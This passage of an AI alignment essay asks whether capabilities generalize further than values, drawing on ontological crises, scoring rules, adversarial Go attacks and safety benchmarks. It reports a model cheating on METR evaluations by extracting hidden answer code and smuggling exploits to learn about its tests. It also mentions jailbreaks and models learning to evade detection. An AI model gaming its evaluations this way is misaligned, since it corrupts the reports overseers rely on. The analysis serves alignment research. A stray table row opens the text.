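| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the fourth place, which is one step from the right-hand end, as the third place was in the old corridor. A programmer who had chosen the third place because it was two steps from the left-hand end would want the agent in the middle. Both descriptions fit the same place in the old corridor, so the goal as written doesn't distinguish them.

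De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it works only for small, simple models. But many ontological crises are probably mild. People who learn quantum physics still want warm rooms, because "room" and "warm" still describe large-scale patterns in the new physics. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that any agent much smaller than its world needs high-level models of things like tables and chairs. A crisis is harder to resolve when a discovery splits what used to be a single thing, as happened to the third place.

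### What would Ev think of XNA?

Designers can face the same problem with their own goals. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes imagines a demigod, Ev, who designed humans to have high genetic fitness, and asks how she would react if they later replaced their DNA with "XNA", an imaginary substitute that never causes cancer. She might be pleased if she wanted them to pass on their genes in any chemical form, or horrified if she cared about DNA in particular. Either goal would have led her to design the same humans 100,000 years ago, and she may never have thought about the difference.

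Byrnes calls such questions "very stupid", because Ev is fictional and readers can give her whichever goal they like. But the dispute about human evolution partly depends on a question of this kind. According to his summary, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think humans have done fairly well by evolution's standard, because they aren't extinct, most still want children, and they or their descendants may colonise the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares point to condoms as evidence against this. The two sides agree about what humans do but extend "fitness" to modern life differently. Natural selection has no wishes, so it's hard to see what would make either extension correct.

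There are at least five views of what could make an extension correct. Each gives a different answer about XNA:

| What makes an extension correct | Whether Ev's goal covers XNA |
|---|---|
| Moral facts | They may show whether the switch is good, but not whether it fits her goal |
| Idealized preferences | It does if she would want the switch after ideal reflection |
| People's answers | It does if she says so when somebody asks |
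| Concept extrapolation | Both readings are candidates, so find out which she prefers |
| A decision | There is no answer until she makes one |

Moral realists hold that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the question about pigs has a correct answer, and an AI can be wrong about it much as it can be wrong about physics. But its answer would be harder to check because, as Carlsmith points out, ethics never provides empirical feedback. We can observe that people have come to agree on a moral claim, but not that the claim is true.

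Moral realism also doesn't determine what alignment requires. If the moral truth were something nearly everybody hated, a model that followed it would not be doing what people want. And moral facts probably don't determine whether an outdated price is a bookkeeping mistake.

### Idealized preferences

Another view is that the right extension is whatever people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very advanced AI should act on these wishes to the extent that they would agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly everyone might agree on not wanting to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagreed about other things.

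LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and decides to take box A, when you know that the diamond is in box B. His volition, unlike his decision, is to have box B, so you would help him by handing him that box.

Fred's case is easy because his goal is clear and his only mistake is about the facts. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* argues that people are usually messier than this. If someone had a fixed goal written down in their brain, we could imagine them knowing more while keeping the goal the same. But then we could read the goal directly and wouldn't need to idealize anything. People have a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits, so a process that turns these into consistent values partly creates the values it is supposed to find.

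Some processes clearly don't produce a person's ideal self, such as brainwashing that leaves someone wanting to eat bricks. It is harder to say which processes do. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would change her too regards that change as brainwashing, though she would regard it as an insight after reading the novel. Whether her ideal self is an egoist therefore depends on whether that self has read it.

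A test that excludes any influence that would work regardless of its content would not exclude the novel if the novel works only because of what it says. The test would also count against ordinary attachments, such as loving whichever town one grew up in.

Many versions of this view give the ideal self all the relevant information. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself that would need a brain the size of a galaxy to hold it. This "Galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something his present self can't understand, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process, but he can't tell whether the process revealed something precious or turned him into an alien.

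Letting each person choose their own process of idealization raises a problem whichever attitudes they use to choose. Their present attitudes are the ones that were supposed to need correcting, and they can't know their idealized attitudes until they have chosen a process.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a simulated pattern will end. Modern people know far more than hunter-gatherers, but that doesn't show that the computer scientist's wishes are what the hunter-gatherer really wanted.

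Idealization still helps with simple mistakes of fact. If the shop owner ignores outdated prices only because she doesn't know they cost her hundreds of pounds a week, we can be fairly confident about what she would want if she knew.

### Asking people, or extending the concept

The bookkeeping model could also ask the owner what to do about outdated prices, which is probably the best solution in most everyday cases. Carlsmith expects that AIs will often be able to do this, but he describes three kinds of case in which it won't work. The situation may be too complicated for people to understand, there may be no time to ask, or the AI may be able to predict that people's answer will depend on how it explains the question. In the third case, the AI chooses the answer by choosing the explanation. Ev, for example, might approve of XNA if she heard about cancer first, but disapprove if she first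 heard that her creatures no longer had any DNA.

Asking people also relies on concepts that an AI has to extend to new situations. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's example of an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible and asks us whether each object counts as a paperclip. Yudkowsky expects the AI to find borderline cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes", as well as of "paperclip".

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a method called concept extrapolation, in which a system works out several ways of extending a concept that fit its training, finds where they disagree, and then acts cautiously or asks for guidance. In the video game CoinRun, for example, "go to the coin" and "go to the right" fit the original training equally well. Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2023 that an agent built on this idea could solve the CoinRun problem without new reward information.

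This method could let a system spot an open question before acting on it. But CoinRun's designers already knew they wanted the coin. For XNA, a system could list "DNA" and "any molecule that carries genes" as candidates, but it would still need a reason to prefer one. It would also need some sense of which candidates to consider, because the sceptic can always invent more rules like quus.

### Deciding

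On the last view, there is no correct extension until somebody decides on one. Carlsmith thinks this may be true of much of ethics. People can still want an AI to extend their values in a way that is "ours", even if they can't say what that way is. He thinks some concepts outside ethics may be similar. When science changes, whether an old concept still applies may depend partly on whether people tend to keep using it or drop it. *On the limits of idealized values* reaches a similar conclusion about a person's own values, which no hypothetical self can settle unless the person lets it.

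A concept can have a correct extension in some new cases and not in others. When a judge decides whether an old ban on vehicles in a park covers electric scooters, the lawmakers may have left the question open. But a ruling that the ban doesn't cover lorries would be a mistake.

If the question about outdated prices was open until the owner decided it, a model that ignored those prices before then did not fail to generalize. It may still have done something wrong if it could detect that the question was open and didn't raise it.

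This view also leaves open who should decide. One reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay argued that people disagree so much about philosophy that many of them must be wrong. AI developers would then apparently have to impose their own tradition on everyone, have AIs somehow reproduce all the traditions, or find a compromise, and the reader found none of these acceptable.

### Grue emeralds

Skills also have to go beyond the examples a system has seen. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the same evidence seems to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined in 2030 will be green and the prediction that they will be grue, which would make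 them blue.

"Grue" sounds artificial because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman pointed out that someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". He thought people rely on "green" rather than "grue" because they have used "green" successfully in past predictions.

Past data don't determine the right extension of a skill any more than they determine the right extension of a value. But if someone digs up an emerald in 2030 and it is green, a model that learned "grue" instead of "green" has made a false prediction, whatever its developers intended. Likewise, if a shop's bookkeeping model learned "quus" instead of addition, the shop's accounts will stop matching its bank balance.

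The agent in the corridor could discover that there were five places by walking around, because its old model made false predictions. But it could not learn which of them its programmer would now want it to stand in, however long it walked.

A goal determines how a skill should extend to new situations only if it is clear what counts as success. For a bridge, this is clear, because it either carries its load or collapses. "Good bookkeeping" is less definite if the accounting rules don't cover prices that change every second, and "good poetry" is vaguer still. Skills judged by standards like these can have the same gaps as values. But basic skills such as addition avoid most of these gaps, since an honest accountant and an embezzler both need 68 + 57 to be 125.

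Whether trained values have a correct extension to new situations affects the comparison between capabilities and alignment. Suppose a model does one sum in each of 100 new situations and gets 90 right. Its owner's wishes are settled in only 70 of those situations, and the model follows them in 63. Where there is a right answer, the model succeeds 90 per cent of the time at both arithmetic and following its owner's wishes. Someone who counted the 30 unsettled situations as alignment failures would put alignment at only 63 per cent and conclude that the model's capabilities had generalized further.

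### Agreement about catastrophes

AI safety may depend very little on the open cases. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* gives the example of someone who doesn't know how to make a "super-plague" but still opposes making one. Whatever Ev thinks about XNA, she would object under either version of her goal if humans died out and left nothing behind.

Carlsmith argues that it takes little philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone, escape its developers' control or lie about its motives. Borderline cases often matter less. Someone who values life may be unsure whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but whatever makes the case doubtful also gives them less reason to care about it. People also constantly get philosophical questions wrong, and this usually doesn't lead to disaster.

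Carlsmith also argues that an AI's motives don't have to match human values fully. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. If the first AI is safe partly because it won't lie to gain power, the second may be safe too. The two concepts only have to agree well enough in the situations the AI meets. People's ideas of honesty also differ a little in strange hypothetical cases, but we can still trust more than one person to be honest.

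How much a small difference in a concept matters depends on how the AI uses the concept. Carlsmith accepts that an AI that reshaped the universe to score as highly as possible on slightly wrong values would probably produce something worthless to people, which he calls the fragility of value. But he hasn't seen a similar argument for the "fragility of corrigibility", the idea that a slightly wrong motive for accepting correction will probably lead to catastrophe. An honest person rules out lies and chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest sentence possible, so her concept of honesty only has to distinguish lies from honest statements well enough.

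One objection is that an AI determined to reach some other goal may still search for a plan that isn't quite a lie but is just as harmful. Its concept of lying could also stop applying as it did before if its understanding of the world changes, which is called an ontological crisis. Or the AI might still know what lying is but decide, after thinking about ethics, that honesty matters less than it had believed.

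Agreement about catastrophes shows that there is a right answer, but an AI may not learn it. It could learn a rule like quus that forbids mass killing in every training situation but allows it in some new one. Nearly everyone would call that a failure, so it makes sense to say that the AI's values didn't generalize. The reach claim and the acquisition claim can therefore be true or false about catastrophes even if many of people's other wishes have no correct extension.

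Carlsmith gives manipulation as an example of something that may be both catastrophic and hard to define. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but an emotional appeal may or may not be. A superintelligent AI might be able to predict and control how people respond to almost anything it says, so it would constantly face unclear cases. It would probably know how people would want to extend the concept to these cases, but it might not be disposed to extend it that way.

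He suggests first building AIs that don't go rogue, then using them to help with problems that require a closer match to human concepts. But people can't put off the problem of manipulation this way, because the AIs that help them will already be able to manipulate them.

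## Are capability and alignment generalization measured by the same standard?

Even when people agree on what a model should do, the comparison between its capabilities and its alignment depends on how they score each. People tend to judge capability by a model's best skill and alignment by its worst disposition. They often score repeated attempts at a single task the same way, so a model counts as able to prove a theorem if one of its proofs is correct, and as unsafe if it commits sabotage once.

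### One success and one failure

Suppose a model solves a hard task on 5 per cent of its tries and keeps a rule, such as never opening files outside its own folder, in 99.9 per cent of its runs. If the tries are independent, the chance that it solves the task at least once in 50 tries is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92,$$

and the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in 1,000 runs is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

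On any single run, the model is about twenty times as likely to follow the rule as to solve the task. Yet someone who tests it this way will probably report that it can do the task and that it breaks the rule.

Benchmarks have names for these two standards. As *Understanding AI Benchmarks* explains, pass@k usually means getting something right at least once in $k$ chances, and pass^k means getting it right all $k$ times. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$,

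$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k=p^k.$$

With 50 tries for both the task and the rule, the results are:

| | One try | At least once in 50 | All 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 5% | 92% | almost 0% |
| Keeps the rule | 99.9% | almost 100% | 95% |

In every column, the model scores higher on keeping the rule than on the skill. The skill looks stronger only if we compare its score in the middle column with the rule's score in the last.

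In practice, tries are often not independent. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others also averages 5 per cent, but giving it 50 tries at each task won't help it solve any more of them. Similarly, a model may break its rule in one run in a thousand because one unusual request always makes it do so. Most users will never see this, but anyone who discovers the request can make the model break the rule whenever they like.

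Published capability scores usually fall between the best case and the worst. METR, for example, reports a 50 per cent time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as the time people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours and 49 minutes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, it fell to 27 minutes when METR required success 80 per cent of the time.

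METR gets such figures from a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. Extending the curve through these two points gives a horizon of about 7 seconds for 99 per cent success and about an eighth of a second for 99.9 per cent. This extrapolation goes too far for METR's data to support, but it gives an idea of how capability would look if people demanded the reliability they expect of a restraint.

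METR's tasks are also forgiving. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself lists "unpunishing" among the ways its tasks differ from real ones. Developers can choose which settings to advertise. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that Sol scored 88.8 on a test of command-line work, and 91.9 in a mode where several agents share the work.

### When unequal costs justify unequal standards

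Different standards make sense when some failures do more harm than others. A mathematician who can check proofs can throw away 49 wrong ones and keep the right one. If each try costs £1 and a proof is worth £500, 50 tries at a 5 per cent success rate cost £50 and bring in about £460 on average. But a shop owner can't throw away the one run in a thousand in which her bookkeeping model sends her savings to a stranger.

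The right standard depends on the consequences of success and failure, not on whether the property is a skill or a disposition. Landing an aeroplane is a skill, but passengers want a pilot who does it safely every time. One report of fraud may be enough, even though reporting it reflects a disposition. If 50 copies of the bookkeeping model examine the same fraudulent ledger, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting the fraud, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will.

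The more harm a failure does, the more risk it carries. When the shop owner raises the model's payment limit from £100 to £10,000, a wrong payment may do a hundred times as much harm, but the model hasn't changed and may fail exactly as often as before. Generalization is about how the failure rate changes between familiar and unfamiliar situations. A restraint that holds in 99.9 per cent of runs, both in training and in a power station, has generalized perfectly, even if the power station needs a far higher rate.

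Someone worried about catastrophe could reply that they only meant that AI will be capable enough in new situations to do terrible harm but not aligned well enough to avoid it. This claim is coherent and may be the one that matters most for policy. But it measures capability and alignment against different thresholds, so it could be true even if alignment generalized further than capabilities.

### Attackers and Go programs

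Restraints also face a harder test than most skills because people deliberately try to break them. Users who want forbidden answers share jailbreaks, but few people try to make a chatbot fail at long division, so skills like that can look more robust than they are.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked the skill of KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, which plays far better than any person. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's network responded to any position, but it couldn't see the network's weights. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

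The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. KataGo plays better when it searches more possibilities before each move, but it still lost most of its games even with more search. The adversary won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo made 4,096 search steps per move, and 72 per cent when it made 10 million.

Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, but it beats KataGo by luring the program into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, because KataGo doesn't detect the threat in time. Human experts have learned the trick and can use it to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

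Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, one of which had KataGo practise from positions in which the trick was under way. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, which took 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence, the adversary won 92 per cent of games with a slight variant of the same trick.

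The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and the program learned to fix them. A variant of the ring attack still beat the final program in 90 per cent of games, but only 42 per cent when the program searched heavily. They also built a program around a different kind of network, a vision transformer, and it lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained adversary.

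Tseng and colleagues found that they could easily defend KataGo against any fixed attack, but the defences didn't carry over to variants that a person would see as the same trick. Safety training has a similar problem when it blocks one jailbreak but not a reworded version. So if we judge KataGo by its worst games, its skill at Go generalizes poorly too, although it beats every human who plays normally.

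There is still one reason to judge a system's restraints by their worst case when nobody is attacking them, which is that the system itself may work against them. If its goals conflict with its rules, finding cases the rules don't cover would help it achieve those goals, whereas finding arithmetic problems it gets wrong rarely would. A fair test of such a system should include the loopholes it is likely to find, because they are among the situations it will meet in use.

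### When cheating counts as capability

Some scores combine capability and alignment, so a change in the score doesn't show which of the two changed. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests its work had to pass.

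The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The 11.3 hours reflect what the model achieves within the rules, given its inclination to break them, and the 270 hours what it can get past the scorer by any means. Neither shows how well Sol would have done if it had tried to solve every task properly, because when a model cheats on a task, testers can't tell whether it could have solved it. To find out, they could close the loopholes and run the same tasks again. They could also change the instructions, since METR thinks the wording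 of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats.

The choice of scoring rule can decide which property seems to generalize further. Suppose a model faces 100 unfamiliar tasks, solves 50 of them honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 20 honestly. Its alignment score is 70 per cent, because it behaved acceptably on every task where it didn't cheat. Its capability score is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 71 per cent if the tester excludes the tasks where it cheated, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The same behaviour can therefore put capability 20 points below alignment or 10 points above it. When cheating counts as success, each instance counts toward capability and against alignment, so the scoring rule itself pushes the two scores apart.

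Alignment scores can also mislead because a model can improve its score either by behaving better or by hiding its misbehaviour better. METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models showed far fewer such tendencies, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to evade detection.

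Evaluators often test capability without testing alignment in the same situations. METR's work on Sol focused on capability, which METR considered the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and said its summary was not an attempt to assess the model's alignment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even capability has become harder to measure.

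### Safety tests that measure capability

The opposite problem occurs when a safety test mostly measures capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. To find tests that allowed this, they gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, combining its results on 12 capability tests with the weighting that captured the most variation between models. They then calculated how closely results on each safety test correlated with this score, counting higher results as safer.

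| Safety test | What a high score requires | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
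| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS correlated more strongly with general capability than a typical pair of capability tests did with each other.

A researcher who used ETHICS to measure alignment would probably conclude that alignment improves along with capability, because both scores would largely measure the same thing. With the sycophancy test, the same researcher would conclude that alignment gets worse as capability improves. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures what a model knows about morality, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do. But they warn against relying on this distinction without checking the correlations. Later work supports the warning, since alignment scores rose with capability even in Petrova and Burden's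 tests of behaviour.

The study also included image classifiers, which help separate the effect of attacks from the difference between skills and restraints. Accuracy on ordinary photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on unusually difficult natural ones. But when an attacker made small, calculated changes to the pictures, the correlation was −0.42, close to the −0.43 for one type of automated jailbreak against chat models. So image recognition, which is a skill, had about the same relation to general ability under deliberate attack as a chatbot's restraint did. The comparison is rough, because the picture attacks were tested on a separate set of models trained to resist them.

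Ren and colleagues include the claim that capabilities might generalize further than alignment in their list of "dubious intuitive arguments" for alignment research. They think that many distinctions between alignment and capability make no practical difference on standard tests. This is a fair criticism of those tests, but it isn't evidence against the claim. A correlation across models shows that more capable models tend to score higher on those tests, but it doesn't show what happens when one model moves from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. Ren and colleagues also accept that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment tests fail to capture them.

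A mixed score can sometimes be split into its parts. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Let $c$ be the model's confidence and $a(c)$ the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. Then

$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a(c)(1-a(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

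A model that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time has a Brier score of 0.09. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time has a worse score, 0.24. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy, so both have zero calibration error, and the difference in their scores comes entirely from accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy in chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy.

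### Lacking a skill or failing to apply a disposition

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, drew a similar distinction for distribution shifts. They trained reward models to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better, then tested them on different kinds of instructions. A reward model might do badly on Spanish instructions because its training to judge instruction-following didn't carry over from English, or because it can't interpret Spanish.

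To tell these apart, the researchers compared two versions of the same model. Let $S$ be its accuracy on the new instructions after training only on the old ones. Let $T$ be its accuracy after training on examples of the new kind, as an estimate of what it is capable of. They define elicitation as

$$\text{El}=\frac{S}{T}.$$

Suppose $S$ is 66 per cent on Spanish instructions. If training on Spanish examples raises accuracy only to 70 per cent, elicitation is 66/70, or 94 per cent, and the main problem is that the model's Spanish is weak. If the training raises accuracy to 98 per cent, elicitation is 66/98, or 67 per cent, and the main problem is that the model could judge Spanish responses well but didn't apply its English training to them.

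Even 67 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because guessing between two responses gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. The researchers therefore also report differential elicitation,

$$\text{DE}=\frac{S-Z}{T},$$

where $Z$ is the accuracy of a simple baseline that always picks the response the language model finds more predictable. If $Z$ is 60 per cent in the Spanish example and $T$ is 98 per cent, the English training has added only about 6 points of elicitation.

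Clymer and colleagues tested 69 distribution shifts. Many looked extreme but had little effect on performance. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge Python programs reached 87 per cent elicitation on questions about American history. The same base model did much worse on shifts designed to reveal whether it had learned something other than the intended behaviour. For example, after training on general instructions, it often preferred plainly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying.

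Lack of skill explains few of these failures, because $T$ was close to 100 per cent for most of the shifts. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the shifts designed to reveal whether a model had learned the wrong lesson. The researchers think the reward models had learned to favour responses that sound like typical internet text, which usually agrees with following instructions. If so, the results fit the acquisition claim better than the reach claim, because the models never learned the intended standard.

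The method has weaknesses. Training on the new examples may teach a model a skill it didn't have, which would make $T$ too high, so the researchers used no more than 650 examples. The model may also pick up on accidental clues to the right answer, so they removed these from some of the datasets.

The main limitation for our question is that $S$ and $T$ are tested differently. The disposition is measured on the new kind of instruction without any practice, but the skill is measured after the model has practised on that kind of instruction. Elicitation can therefore show that a model had a skill and failed to apply it, but not whether the skill would have generalized across the shift more easily than the disposition.

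### What a like-for-like test would hold fixed

For a fairer test, researchers could train the bookkeeping model in shops to spot duplicate payments, which is a skill, and to report its own mistakes, which reflects a disposition. They would then measure both in hospitals.

Capability and alignment have to be tested under the same shift. If researchers measure a model's skill in ordinary hospitals and its honesty in hospitals that reward flattering figures, any difference may come from the hospitals. Public debate often makes a similar mistake by comparing benchmark results for capability with real incidents for alignment. Capabilities can also be weaker outside benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. Because the choice of shift can decide the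 result, researchers should also choose a range of shifts in advance.

The number of tries has to match as well. If the model gets 50 chances to find a duplicate payment, it should get 50 chances to report a mistake, and both scores should use the same rule, such as the average success rate, at least one success, or success on every try. If attackers spend a month looking for ways to stop it from reporting mistakes, others should spend a month looking for ledgers in which it misses duplicate payments.

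The baseline includes how well the model does in shops. A skill that works 5 per cent of the time can lose only 5 percentage points, whereas a restraint that works 99.9 per cent of the time can lose nearly 100. Ideally, both would start at about the same level. Researchers should also subtract what the model would do by chance or without the training, as Clymer and colleagues did. Whether the amount of training should match depends on the claim. The reach claim is about models as developers build them, so the training doesn't have to be balanced. But to show that alignment is inherently harder to generalize, researchers would have to give both the same amount and variety of training.

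Finally, both properties need the same threshold, or the same scale if the researchers compare how much each one falls. Suppose the model finds 90 per cent of duplicate payments in shops and 45 per cent in hospitals, while it reports its mistakes 99.99 per cent of the time in shops and 99.9 per cent in hospitals. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the honesty carries over to hospitals and the skill doesn't. If we measure the decline instead, the answer depends on the scale:

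| Way of measuring the decline | Skill | Honesty | Which held up worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 45 | 0.09 | Skill |
| Drop on the probit scale | 1.41 | 0.63 | Skill |
| Drop in log odds | 2.40 | 2.30 | Nearly equal |
| Failure rate multiplied by | 5.5 | 10 | Honesty |

None of these scales is right for every purpose, so researchers should choose one in advance and explain their choice. The choice matters less when the differences are large. For example, if the skill stayed at 90 per cent in hospitals while honesty fell from 99.99 to 60 per cent, honesty would have held up worse on all four scales.
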